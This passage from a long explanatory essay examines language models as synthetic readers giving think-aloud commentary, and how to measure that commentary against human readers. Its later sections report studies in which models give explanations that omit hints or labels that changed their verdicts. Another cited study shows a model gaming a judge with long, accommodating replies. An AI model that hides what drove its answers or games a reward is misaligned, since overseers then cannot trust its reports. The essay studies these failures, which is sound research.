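Wang and colleagues tested whether four models could predict a shopper's next action with and without the profile. The profile didn't help any model predict the exact action. GPT-4.1, the best of them, predicted 21.5% of actions exactly with it and 22.1% without it. The profile did improve all four models' predictions of the type of thing a person would click on, by 1 to 4.5 points. A profile may improve a model's idea of someone's general tendencies without revealing much about their next step. If a model learns that Hanna is 34 and likes crime novels, it may write more about the missing man, but neither fact would lead it to write about her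 grandfather.

The researchers also removed the shoppers' earlier answers about their reasons, though each shopper had given only a few. They conclude that these answers help most models, but removing them barely changed exact accuracy. Two models lost less than a point and two gained slightly.

A person's own thoughts were much more useful in *ThoughtTrace*. When Jin and colleagues added them to the conversation history, the similarity between predicted and actual next messages rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. Some of this gain may simply reflect that someone who privately finds a reply too vague is likely to ask for detail next. Still, the result suggests that Hanna's protocols on other passages would give a model more information about her than a list of her traits would.

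Think-aloud protocols from other people can at least show the model how people talk as they think. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a model recordings of real shoppers thinking aloud as examples, then had it write reasons for other shoppers' actions. Their experiments test the value of the written reasons as a whole, so they don't show what the examples contributed. Examples should include dull remarks and silences, because a model given only the most interesting protocols will probably imitate an unusually interesting reader.

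### Fine-tuning on what people report

*MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulated user for training AI agents. Its developers started with models that had learned to predict people's next messages in conversations, fine-tuned them on 2,155 *ThoughtTrace* conversations that include the users' reported thoughts, and then trained them further with rewards. The simulator writes a thought and then a message, and the agent receives only the message.

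A simulated reader could learn from think-aloud protocols in the same way, but *ThoughtTrace* itself is a poor substitute for them. It contains typed thoughts about a chatbot's replies, and many are reasons that people had to come up with when asked. A model trained on these thoughts learns how people explain their messages, which may differ considerably from what they think as they read.

Training on human behaviour without reported thoughts has had mixed results. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), fine-tuned models imitated mathematics students much better than models that were only given instructions, but still not well. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a large collection of human actions only partly closed the gap between how people and models approach a task.

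Fine-tuning can also make a simulation worse. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write as particular people would, including 209 frequent reviewers of books on Amazon. Another model scored how well the key points of the generated text matched those of the person's real text. Fine-tuning on real responses lowered the original model's average score across six kinds of writing from 9.5 to 6.5 out of 100. The fine-tuned model picked up people's tone but often expressed the opposite opinion. A synthetic reader with this flaw would sound like Hanna but often dislike what she liked.

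Wu and colleagues did better by rewarding the model for describing a person's state of mind before writing the response. The descriptions covered six aspects, including emotion, stance and values, and a judge model checked each description against what the person wrote. This raised the average to 13.2 and the score on book reviews to 18.5, compared with 13.6 for the original model. But the judge could only check the descriptions against the finished text, so a bored reviewer who wrote a polite review would have taught the model to describe a polite state of mind.

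Training on a judge's rewards can also make a model's predictions worse. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. When a judge model rewarded similarity to the real line, the rewards rose steadily, but the model got worse at predicting what people said. Its predictions got even worse when it could write out thoughts first, because it used them to produce long, accommodating replies that the judge scored highly. When people compared these replies with the real ones, they never preferred the model's.

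The researchers had more success when they rewarded a thought only for making the real line more probable. In Hanna's case, *x* would be the text so far, *y* her actual remark and *z* a thought that the model writes in between. Training increases the average of

log p(y | x, z)

over the thoughts *z* that the model tends to write for *x*. This average can't exceed log p(y | x), the log-probability of the remark given the text alone, so increasing it raises a lower limit on how probable the model finds Hanna's words. People preferred the resulting model's lines to the real ones 49.75% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell which was better. Plain fine-tuning achieved 47.25%, and with only 100 samples that difference is too small to matter.

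*HumanLM* shows that training on a judge's rewards can work. Its judge compared several attempts at once and scored one aspect at a time, which may have made it harder to exploit. Wu and colleagues checked the result with 111 people, who each wrote their own response to an online post and compared it with responses from three models. *HumanLM*'s response was the closest match for 41.4% of them, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the others. Any project that trains a synthetic reader on a judge's scores needs a similar check with people.

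Neither method rewards a thought because someone had it. Gandhi and colleagues' method, for example, would reward the thought "this reader says 'huh' a lot" if it made Hanna's next remark easier to predict.

### Keeping later sentences away from the model

With any of these methods, the developer must also decide how much of the text the model receives at once. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), a paper on detective stories, defines a *reader model* as one whose beliefs, after paragraph *i*, about who committed the crime depend only on paragraphs 1 to *i*. A model that receives the whole story and an instruction to react paragraph by paragraph does not meet this condition.

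The invented comments below show what can go wrong with the ferry passage.

| Sentence | Model has the whole passage | Model has only the text so far |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry was late, so Piet counted the gulls on the harbour wall. | "I can picture the wall, the gulls, the old man at the end." | "Late ferry. He's bored." |
| There were eleven. | "Eleven, so one is going to disappear." | "Okay, eleven." |
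| When he looked up from his watch there were ten, and the old man at the far end was gone as well. | "And there goes the old man." | "Hang on, what old man?" |
| Piet decided it was none of his business and went to buy a coffee. | "The coffee is a nice touch." | "He's just leaving? Ha." |

No first-time reader could make the first comment in the middle column, because the passage doesn't mention the old man until he has gone. The next comment is harder to judge, since a suspicious reader might guess that a gull will disappear. If the model makes that guess in most of its attempts and hardly any real readers do, later text has probably leaked into the comment. The leak also removes the confusion at the third sentence, which may be what the author wanted to learn about.

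A model told to react as if reading a text for the first time still has the ending in its input. Research on *surprisal*, a measure of how unexpected each word is to a model, suggests how strong the effect of that input can be. Surprisal normally helps predict how long people take to read a word. In *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (2024), surprisal fell almost to zero when a paragraph was already in the model's input, and it no longer predicted reading times, even for people rereading the paragraph. The model was very small, and surprisal is not commentary, but a larger model can also draw on sentences already in its input.

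Withholding the later text is safer. The developer sends the first sentence and stores the model's comment, then sends the first two sentences together with that comment, and so on. *MeReader* (2026), an e-book reading assistant, uses a similar restriction to avoid spoilers. It searches and answers only from the part of the book the reader has reached, instead of removing spoilers from a finished answer.

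The request at each stop can also be narrower than "think aloud". In an extension of the story-writing system in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, a model lists the five questions readers would most likely have at each point. After the third sentence of the ferry passage, one question would presumably be where the old man went. Such a list is useful to an author, but it describes readers in general and will contain five questions even where a real reader has none.

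A developer can test for leakage by changing the ending. If the ferry arrives and nobody disappears, comments on the first two sentences should be the same as before, apart from random variation between attempts. Withholding the later text guarantees this unless something else gives the ending away. A title such as "The Vanishing" could do so, and so could the model's training if the story is well known.

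Some commentary should come from a model that has the whole text. The essay raters who agreed most with their colleagues usually read to the end before judging, and an editor rereading a text knows what will happen. Presenting comments made with this knowledge as first reactions is a mistake.

### Commentary before or after the verdict

A model can write its commentary and then rate the passage, or rate it and then comment. In the first case the rating can depend on the commentary, and in the second the commentary can depend on the rating. The difference is hard to see while the rating stays at 5. Suppose instead that a developer makes the model begin its answer with a 2:

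> 2. Piet's indifference drains the tension from the scene, and the coffee is an anticlimax.

If the answer has to begin with a 6, the same two details can become strengths:

> 6. Piet's indifference is chilling, and the coffee is a perfectly judged anticlimax.

These answers are also invented, but they show why commentary written after a rating is weak evidence of what led to the rating. Similarly, the people in the photograph experiment explained choices they hadn't made.

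Writing the commentary before the rating can change the rating, and sometimes improves it. In *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling* (2024), models rated counselling conversations more accurately when they first picked out evidence and explained it. This helps with automatic rating, but someone who wants commentary without changing the ratings should compare ratings collected with and without it, as they would to test for reactivity in people.

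Putting the commentary first also doesn't ensure that the rating depends on it. A 5 may already be the model's most likely rating before it writes any commentary. The title of *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reflects this possibility.

For comparison with a human reference set, the model should comment, rate and explain in the same order as the people did.

### Writing thoughts backward from a rating

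The quickest way to add thoughts to existing human ratings is to show a model the passage and Hanna's rating of 5, then ask what she was thinking. The model's answer will always be a justification, because it is written to explain a rating that has already been given.

Zhang and colleagues don't show the model the human's rating, so it can't produce reasoning to fit it, but they keep only the attempts that end in that rating. A model that chose numbers from 1 to 7 at random would match Hanna's rating of 5 at least once in eight attempts 71% of the time. Matches on the first attempt, across many readers and texts, are much better evidence that the model is following something real than matches after repeated attempts.

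*Beyond Action Imitation* (2026), a study of simulated users in online advertising, distinguishes between cases where a model could infer a person's real action from their history and harder cases where it had to be told the action. It warns that thoughts written for the harder cases may contain "hallucinated thinking", so a judge model filters them for qualities such as fluency, coherence and fit with the action. A good explanation would pass this filter even if it never occurred to the person.

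Thoughts generated to explain actions already recorded can still be useful as training material. Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a reason for every action in 31,865 shopping sessions, then trained smaller models to produce a reason before each action. One model's accuracy at predicting the next action was 15.77%, compared with 9.31% when it was trained on the actions alone. Another model improved only from 16.67% to 17.26%, though it also got better at predicting whether a session would end in a purchase. On the *OPeRA* data, the second model's accuracy rose from 32.04% to 35.14%.

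The benefit was less clear when the task was to write like a particular person. In *HumanLM*'s tests, adding backward-written thoughts to the fine-tuning data raised the average score from 6.5 to 8.6, still below the original model's 9.5. A rough idea of a shopper's purpose may be enough to narrow down their next click because the options are limited, whereas a book review can go wrong in many more ways.

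Lu and colleagues say their invented reasons are meant only to help a model predict what people do, not to reproduce how people think. For simulated interviews or research on cognition, they recommend training on real think-aloud data. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) makes the outsider's role explicit by having a model explain people's survey answers from a social scientist's perspective.

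Writing backward is therefore acceptable when the developer uses the thoughts to improve predictions and tests those predictions on people whose answers the model was not given. It is also reasonable for listing possible explanations of a surprising rating before asking readers about them. But the resulting comments are not evidence of why Hanna gave a 5, and they should not replace human protocols in a reference set. Every stored comment should carry a label saying whether its writer was given the rating, since a later user can't tell from the wording.

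### Filling the gaps in human protocols

Some researchers hope that models can supply what people leave out when they think aloud. In *Cognitive Echo*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2025) turn a tutoring system's records of students' work into accounts of a learner's exchanges with a teacher, then train models on these accounts to act as different kinds of students. The simulated students then give retrospective think-alouds. Zheng and colleagues argue that this makes such reports more complete and authentic without interrupting anyone, and reveals what the simulated students "genuinely think".

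The records give the models more information than a plain instruction would, but the scoring in a companion paper doesn't test whether the added thoughts are authentic. Zheng and colleagues scored the simulated reports from 1 to 5 for correct knowledge, logical coherence, analysis of errors, detail and consistency of style. The scoring prompts contain the mathematics problem and the simulated response, but no real student's think-aloud for comparison. A model that explains everything would score higher on detail than a real student who mutters "Two atoms".

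A model also can't recover a thought from a log if the thought left no trace there. If the log showed that Hanna paused for a long time at the third sentence, a model could attribute the pause to confusion about the old man, a memory or a sip of water. Any of these explanations would make the protocol look more complete, but the log couldn't show which was right. Zheng and colleagues also suggest using simulated students to train teachers. The method suits that purpose better, because a trainee can practise responding to a plausible mistake even if no student ever made it.

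## Measuring how closely synthetic commentary matches human commentary

The polished paragraph about gulls and pacing clearly does not sound like Hanna. It is harder to tell how different it is, and whether another volunteer would have sounded more like her. Researchers can determine both from twenty human protocols on the same passage, provided they compare people and models in the same way.

### What ten chemistry students said

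Borchers and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's remarks with those of ten chemistry students working in a tutoring program. The program recorded whether the students got each step right, so each of the 630 remarks comes with an outcome.

GPT-4.1 wrote its remarks under two conditions. The short context contained only the student's previous remark, while the long context also included the problem, the student's earlier entries, the part of the screen the student was working on and the tutor's feedback.

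To compare meanings, the researchers turned each remark into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They compared these lists using *cosine similarity*, which is about 0 for unrelated texts. The model's remarks scored only .16 on this measure with the short context and .19 with the long one.

The researchers also measured how closely each remark followed from its context. The model's remarks were closer to the context than the students' were, by .22 with the short context and .44 with the long one. When a student said, "Let's get the second hint," the model set out the whole solution. Part of the .44 may reflect repetition, because the long context included the problem itself. Restating the problem would raise the model's score, while students had no reason to read out a problem they could see on the screen.

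GPT-4.1 also predicted whether the student would get the next step right, either as a probability or as a yes or no.

| Context | Average probability of success | Steps predicted "yes" | Steps students got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 69% | 42% | 36% |
| Long | 83% | 56% | 36% |

The model overestimated the students in every condition, and more so when it was given more information about the problem. But the error depended heavily on the form of the question. With the short context, asking for a plain yes or no reduced it from 33 points to 6. The model was also poor at predicting which steps students would get wrong. Given one step a student got right and one a student got wrong, its probabilities would rank them correctly 53% of the time with the short context and 57% with the long one, compared with 50% for guessing.

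These results are a weak guide to how well a model can imitate a reader. They come from an old model, bare prompts, and only ten students, who were solving problems with right answers rather than judging a text. A small open model, WizardLM-2, also produced overly smooth remarks and overestimated the students, so the pattern is not unique to GPT-4.1, but WizardLM-2 is no closer to current models than GPT-4.1 is.

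The .16 also lacks a human ceiling, meaning a score for how closely two students match each other. Where one student said "Two atoms", another might have said "six, okay" and scored just as low. The model's .19 would be nearly as good as anyone could expect if two students at the same step typically scored .20 against each other, but very poor if they scored .60.

### How close people come to each other

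A researcher with twenty protocols on the ferry passage can estimate the ceiling by splitting the readers at random into two groups of ten. The researcher uses one group as the standard and compares the other group with it, then compares ten synthetic readers with the same standard. Repeating this with many random splits shows how much the result depends on how the readers were split.

The groups must be the same size, because an average over many readers is steadier than one reader's responses. The literary ratings collected by Su and colleagues show that an unequal comparison can mislead. They correlated the rise and fall of each reader's ratings with the other readers' average, and GPT-5.6-sol's ratings with the average of all readers.

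| Compared with the average reader | Pleasantness | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| A typical single reader | .52 | .27 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | .73 | .61 |
| A curve based only on position in the excerpt | .17 | .47 |

The model came closer to the average than a typical reader did, but this does not make it more human than the readers. Personal reactions largely cancel out in an average. Hanna's memory of her grandfather moves her away from the average reader, and a model without such memories has less to move it away. For arousal, even a curve calculated only from the other 38 excerpts came closer to the average than the typical reader did, simply by rising through the excerpt as the ratings generally did. A score above the ceiling may therefore mean only that the model's responses are blander than any person's.

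A useful safeguard is to compare the model's output with human responses to the wrong text. Su and colleagues did this after removing general trends from the human ratings. The three models' ratings matched human ratings of the right excerpt better than those of the typical wrong one, by .45 to .57, but the right excerpt was the best match of all 39 in only 8–21% of cases, against 2.6% by chance. The same test works for comments such as "The pacing is assured", which would match human remarks about almost any story and so should count for little as a response to a particular one.

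Five measures cover most of what can go wrong, and each needs its own comparison with people.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words per comment, and how often the reader says nothing | The difference between two groups of readers |
| Coherence | Similarity of each comment to the sentence and to the reader's previous comment | The difference in that similarity between two groups of readers |
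| Mix of comment types | Half the summed differences between the shares of each type | The same distance between two groups of readers |
| Spread between readers | How much individual readers' comments on one text differ | The difference in spread between two groups of readers |
| Prediction of one person's verdict | Accuracy when a judge predicts the person's rating from commentary written in their name | Accuracy from the person's own comments, and the person's agreement with their own earlier rating |

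### Length and coherence

The polished paragraph has 61 words to Hanna's 20, but one reader is too few to set a standard for length. Larger samples also show a difference. *A Penny for Your Prompts*, a 2026 study of how to detect AI-written survey answers, compares people's and models' explanations of how they wanted drone operators to handle their data. The median answer was 12 words for people and 31 for models. People typically mentioned one theme and models four.

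Length is also easy to correct. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (France and Albinsson, 2026) compared six models with 173 American students who gave their impressions of five cities. The students wrote up to four words or phrases for each city and completed a friend's reply about having had a great or a terrible time there. Market researchers call such exercises *projective techniques*, which may reveal associations that a direct question would miss.

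The students' answers were among the shortest in all three exercises. A prompt that encouraged creativity made the models' answers about 18 words longer on average than the basic prompt did. When the researchers asked the models to sample from the full range of possible answers and also gave them 10 or 50 real answers as examples, the increase shrank to about two words. Matching the length of human answers this way is useful because a synthetic reader shouldn't lecture, but the shorter comments may still be about the wrong things.

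Coherence needs more care because human comments can follow from the text without following from each other. Hanna's "Wait, was there an old man?" follows from the sentence she has just read, while "Coffee" is unrelated to her previous remark about the man. Measuring these two links separately would show whether a model reacts to the text or mainly continues its own argument. A developer can also lower the score by adding false starts and random changes of subject, so a good score is convincing only if the comments also fit the text they were written for better than they fit other texts.

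### The mix of comments

The figures below are invented. They show the share of comments of each type from two groups of human readers and from a set of synthetic protocols on the same texts. The six types condense the ten categories in van den Broek's coding scheme by counting repetition as paraphrase and grouping all kinds of inference together.

| Type of comment | Human group A | Human group B | Model | Model minus group A |
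|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | .45 | .39 | .15 | −.30 |
| Inference | .30 | .33 | .25 | −.05 |
| Association | .10 | .12 | .05 | −.05 |
| Affect | .07 | .08 | .15 | +.08 |
| Monitoring | .05 | .03 | .05 | 0 |
| Evaluation | .03 | .05 | .35 | +.32 |

To compare two mixes, take the difference for each type, ignore the minus signs, add the differences up and halve the total:

D = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |p₆ − q₆|)

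Here *p* and *q* are the two groups' shares of each type. For the model and group A, the differences are .30, .05, .05, .08, 0 and .32. They add up to .80, and D is half of that, .40, because the sum counts each mismatched comment twice, once as missing from one type and once as surplus in another. This means that 40% of the model's comments would have to change type for its mix to match group A's.

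The model's distance from group A is .40, five times the .08 between the two human groups. Using group B as the standard changes little, since the model's distance from it is .39. The individual rows show that the model evaluates too much and paraphrases the story too little. Evaluation accounts for .32 of the .40 surplus, and paraphrase accounts for most of the shortfall.

Some researchers use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares mixes through the ratios between shares. It is harder to interpret because its value depends on which mix is the standard. In this example it is 1.05 bits if the standard is the human mix and .71 bits if it is the model's. It also becomes infinite if the model produces a type of comment that the human standard lacks. Halved differences are the same whichever mix is the standard, and they are always finite.

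Reviews of scientific papers provide the best evidence on how the focus of human and model commentary differs in practice, because many conferences publish them. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) sorted the strengths and weaknesses in reviews of 685 papers by topic and by the quality they assessed. Human experts divided their attention fairly evenly among validity, novelty and clarity. The models concentrated on validity, methods and experiments, and often overlooked novelty and the choice of problem.

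A single measure of the distance between synthetic and human comments could hide differences between praise and criticism. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that models with simple prompts matched the mix of strengths that humans mention more closely than purpose-built reviewing systems did, but matched the mix of weaknesses less closely.

Researchers should compare what the comments on each text are about, as well as the overall mix of comments, because synthetic comments can match the human mix and still be about the wrong things. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that models and people raised broadly similar topics across all papers, but that their topics differed when reviews of the same paper were compared. A synthetic reader could likewise make the same share of confused remarks as human readers, but be confused by the ferry's lateness when they are confused by the old man.

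*Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) cites earlier large-scale research in which, in some comparisons, GPT-4's points overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' points overlapped with each other. This is encouraging, but if two reviewers rarely raise the same point, a model can match that overlap by raising a few common objections, and may still miss the points that only one reviewer noticed.

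*Mind the Blind Spots* used a language model to label the comments, and such a model may classify polished sentences more reliably than half-finished ones. People should therefore code a sample of human and synthetic comments without knowing which is which. Another risk is testing simulated readers on the data used to tune them. *KnowledgeGain* adjusted its simulated readers until the distribution of their answers was as close as possible to the human one, which is sensible for a tool that scores news articles. However, a small distance on the same data shows only that the adjustment worked, so the test needs readers and texts that were not used for tuning.

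### Why matching verdicts would not close the gap

If the developer now adjusts the model's ratings until their average on every text equals the human average, the distance stays at .40, because it depends on the comments, which haven't changed. Su and colleagues' models followed readers' ratings quite well without writing any comments.

Keeping only the protocols that end in the right rating would not work much better. If the model writes like a reviewer whether it gives a 3 or a 6, the protocols that are kept will contain as many evaluations as the discarded ones. Out of every hundred comments, 35 would be evaluations instead of three. An author would think that readers are constantly judging the prose, when they are mostly trying to work out what is going on. A model trained on these protocols would learn the same false picture of how people read, even though the ratings were correct.

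*Think Together and Work Better* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2025) introduces *InteractEval*, a system for scoring texts, and shows how commentary can help predict verdicts without resembling a reader's thoughts. The researchers gave four human experts and four language models the same definitions of four qualities of a news summary, along with sample summaries and their scores. The experts said aloud why they thought each summary had received its score, while the models wrote down what a judge should consider. GPT-4 turned these points into a checklist of yes-or-no questions and answered them for new summaries. The share of "yes" answers became the score.

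Checklists based on the experts' points were better at predicting human scores for coherence and fluency, which concern the summary's structure and language. Checklists based on the models' points were better for consistency and relevance, which require comparing the summary with the original article. None of the differences between human and model checklists was statistically significant, so the results do not support Chu and colleagues' conclusion that people and models have different strengths.

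Combining the experts' and models' points gave the best results overall, with an average correlation of about .72 with human scores, compared with .63 and .62 for two earlier methods that also used GPT-4. The combined checklist significantly outperformed the models' checklists on fluency and consistency, but significantly outperformed the experts' checklists only on consistency. It drew on eight contributors and the others on at most four, so some of the gain may come from having more opinions.

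The experiment provides little evidence of how closely the models' commentary resembles human commentary. The experts were explaining scores that someone else had already given, so their remarks are a Level 3 report in Ericsson and Simon's terms, not a record of how they judged a text themselves. The models were also told to avoid anything specific to the samples, an instruction that the experts' procedure does not mention. This may partly explain why reviewers later found the experts' points about fluency more concrete and the models' more general. The study does give a good reason to use both people and models when designing a checklist, since the models don't need to sound like readers for that purpose.

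### How much readers differ from each other

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that three human examiners gave the same Thai bar exam answer scores of 1, 7 and 8. It attributes the split to the candidate's failure to cite the section of the law containing the rule they applied. One examiner treated this omission as decisive, while the other two gave credit for the analysis. Three models from different companies gave the answer similar scores, in between those of the examiners. A candidate who saw only the models' comments would not learn that one of the three examiners considered the answer nearly worthless.

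Two other studies show a similar pattern. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three models used a narrower part of the rating scale than human reviewers did on 300 papers submitted to a large AI conference. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), a study of how people in different cultures express feelings, found an average correlation of .72 between one model's answers and another's, but only .47 between models and people. Using several models is therefore a poor way to get a varied panel of readers.

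Free-text answers show the same narrowness, although it is easy to miss in a single answer. In the survey about drones, each model's answer covered more themes than a person's, but the models' answers were more similar to each other, averaging .54 against .35 for people. A wish to have personal data deleted appeared in nearly 30% of the people's answers and 11% of the models' answers. Part of the difference in similarity may come from length, because long answers that each cover four themes are more likely to overlap. Comparing the themes directly avoids this problem.

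Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, examined how models answer when given an identity to imitate. They recruited 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups in the United States and collected 100 answers per group from each of four models. On every question and by nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than those of real members of the group. GPT-4's hundred answers typically covered only three of the five possible positions.

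When the models answered as a person with impaired vision, their answers were also often closer to what other people wrote when imitating such a person than to what people with impaired vision wrote themselves. This effect did not appear when the models judged whether a message was toxic, because identity made little difference to the answers. So a demographic profile may do less harm in a rating task than in an interview about someone's life, but it may also add very little. The models date from 2023, so the exact figures may no longer apply, but the more recent studies suggest that the lack of variety persists.

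The obvious remedy is to raise the model's *temperature*, which makes unlikely words more likely. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's wording became as varied as that of humans only when its answers had stopped making sense, and the meaning of its answers never became as varied. France and Albinsson had more success with newer models. At a high temperature and with a prompt that asked for a wide range of answers, Gemini 2.5 came close to the students on measures of vocabulary variety.

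France and Albinsson point out that similar statistics do not guarantee similar content. Much of Gemini's variety came from elaborate compounds such as "gumbo-scented" and "wallet-emptying", while the students used plainer words and described a different range of things. Casinos featured prominently in the students' impressions of the cities, but Gemini mentioned them too rarely for them to form a topic. The students and the models both associated Nashville with country music and hot chicken, but the models gave much more weight to bachelorette parties. France and Albinsson did not compare one half of the students with the other, so it is unclear how many of these differences would also appear between two groups of people.

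For the ferry passage, a researcher could count how many different things ten readers react to and how often two readers react to the same one. If ten synthetic readers all react only to the old man's disappearance, that counts as one thing, even if each describes it differently. If the human readers also mention the missing gull, the late ferry and a grandfather, the synthetic panel is too narrow.

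### Predicting what one reader will decide

A synthetic panel can disagree as much as the human panel does and still give individual members the wrong opinions. To test whether commentary written in Hanna's name reflects her opinions, a researcher must first delete any statement of the verdict, such as "I like that," and can then ask a judge, either a person or another model, to guess Hanna's rating from the rest. The judge's accuracy with Hanna's own comments, after the same deletions, gives an upper limit for comparison. Its accuracy with another reader's comments shows how well it can guess without knowing anything about her.

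*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models can predict individual people's views, includes several of these comparisons. The researchers interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and zoning. Models then used the interviews to predict each person's current views and how new information would change them. To set a ceiling for the models' accuracy, the researchers asked some participants the same questions again after 14 days.

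| | Current views | Views after new information |
|---|---|---|
| The same people 14 days later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Best system | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview on that topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o with demographic facts only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |

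The figures for new information count an answer as correct if it is within one point on a 5-point scale or two points on a 10-point scale. Guessing the most common answer, shown in the last row, already achieves 58.2%, and GPT-4o beat that by only five percentage points even after reading a whole interview. For current views, the best systems closed about 62% of the gap between guessing the most common answer and the ceiling, but for views after new information they closed only 38%. The ceiling is uncertain because it comes from just 13 people.

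The models did use what they learned about the individual. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o a different participant's interview on the same topic, its accuracy on new information fell from 63.1% to 39.3%. But what the models learned from an interview on one topic helped little with another. Someone's interview about surveillance was not much more useful than their demographic details for predicting their views on building rules. Hanna's comments on other story openings may therefore help a model imitate her response to the ferry passage, but her comments on newspaper editorials may be almost useless.

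The models also had trouble predicting whether a person would change their mind. On healthcare, GPT-4o predicted this correctly only 49% of the time, although it got the direction of a change right 89% of the time. This is a serious weakness for testing revisions on synthetic readers. If a revision has Piet walk home instead of buying coffee, a model may correctly predict that Hanna would like the passage less if she reacted to the change, but not whether she would react.

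A model can also be accurate on separate questions and still misrepresent the person answering them. Zhang, Liang and colleagues, in *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, used interviews with 19 staff members of after-school programmes to predict their answers to a questionnaire about exercise. The models followed the general trend of each question, but their answers varied less than people's and did not reproduce the correlations between answers to different questions. The equivalent in a reading study would be getting every story's average rating right but missing that readers who enjoy the ferry passage tend to dislike sentimental endings. Checking for such patterns requires the same people to rate many texts, and 19 people are too few to establish the patterns reliably.

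Estimating Hanna's ceiling also requires a second rating. If she gives the ferry passage a 5 today and a 4 in two weeks, no model can be expected to predict her rating exactly. Remembering the first rating could make her look more consistent than she is, so the researcher should have her rate many other passages in between. Her comments are also worth collecting again. If she laughs at the coffee both times but mentions her grandfather only once, a synthetic protocol that leaves him out differs from her comments no more than her two sets of comments differ from each other.

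## Testing whether the commentary reflects how the model reached its verdict

A model's commentary can closely resemble human comments without affecting its rating. A language model produces each word, including the rating, from all the text before it. For the ferry passage, that text includes the instructions, the passage, the line about the prize and any commentary written so far. The model has learned from many examples how people justify ratings, so it can write a good justification for a 5 whatever led to the 5.

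A model's explanation can differ from how it reached its answer even in simple arithmetic. Researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal workings as it added 36 and 59 found rough estimation and something like a lookup table alongside ordinary addition. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an explanation that looks reasonable but omits how the model got there. It is also the explanation anyone would have guessed, and Nisbett and Wilson found the same pattern when people explained themselves.

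Tracing a model's internal workings takes a lot of computing power, and even experts can find the results hard to interpret. Most researchers therefore change something the model reads or has written and check how the verdict responds.

### Adding a cue

The line about the prize can serve as a test. A researcher asks for ratings with and without the line and, if the ratings differ, checks whether the commentary mentions the prize as an influence. The paragraph about gulls fails this test because it never mentions the prize, which raised the rating.

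Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. They gave models example questions whose correct answers were always in the same position, such as option B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that option for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result rules out the idea that a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

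Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, disclose more of what influences their answers than other models do, but they still leave a lot out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer suggested by the user or placed in hidden data. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought isn't evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

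A model may also change its answer by chance. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 questions without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. Counting such changes as effects of a hint will make some faithful reasoning look unfaithful. Chen and colleagues corrected for random guessing among all the options, but not for guessing among the two or three that a model had failed to rule out.

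Results also depend on the hints and on how researchers count mentions. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, well above Chen and colleagues' 39%. A DeepSeek model without reasoning training did so 7% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated Chen and colleagues' test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. But three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

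Young also searched for keywords and found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are much shorter, so some of the difference may come from ordinary summarising. Either way, a developer who keeps only the final explanation may be discarding the more informative text.

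In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 100 pairs of stories, which have no correct answer, and 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. They gave the texts invented labels, such as "written recently" or "written by a human expert", and then swapped the labels within each pair. On average, swapping the labels changed how often a model chose the first text by about 23 percentage points for stories and 18 for factual answers. The models mentioned the labels in only 2% of their explanations for stories and 10% for factual answers.

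Those percentages cover all the explanations, including those for verdicts the labels did not affect. But even if every explanation that mentioned the label had accompanied a changed verdict, the models would have acknowledged the label in at most about one in eleven changed verdicts on stories. For factual answers, the same calculation gives an upper limit of more than half, so the case against those explanations is much weaker.

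Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it affected the verdict, either. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual answers, although swapping the ethnicity labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points. Counting mentions as honesty would credit the model for citing a label that had almost no effect.

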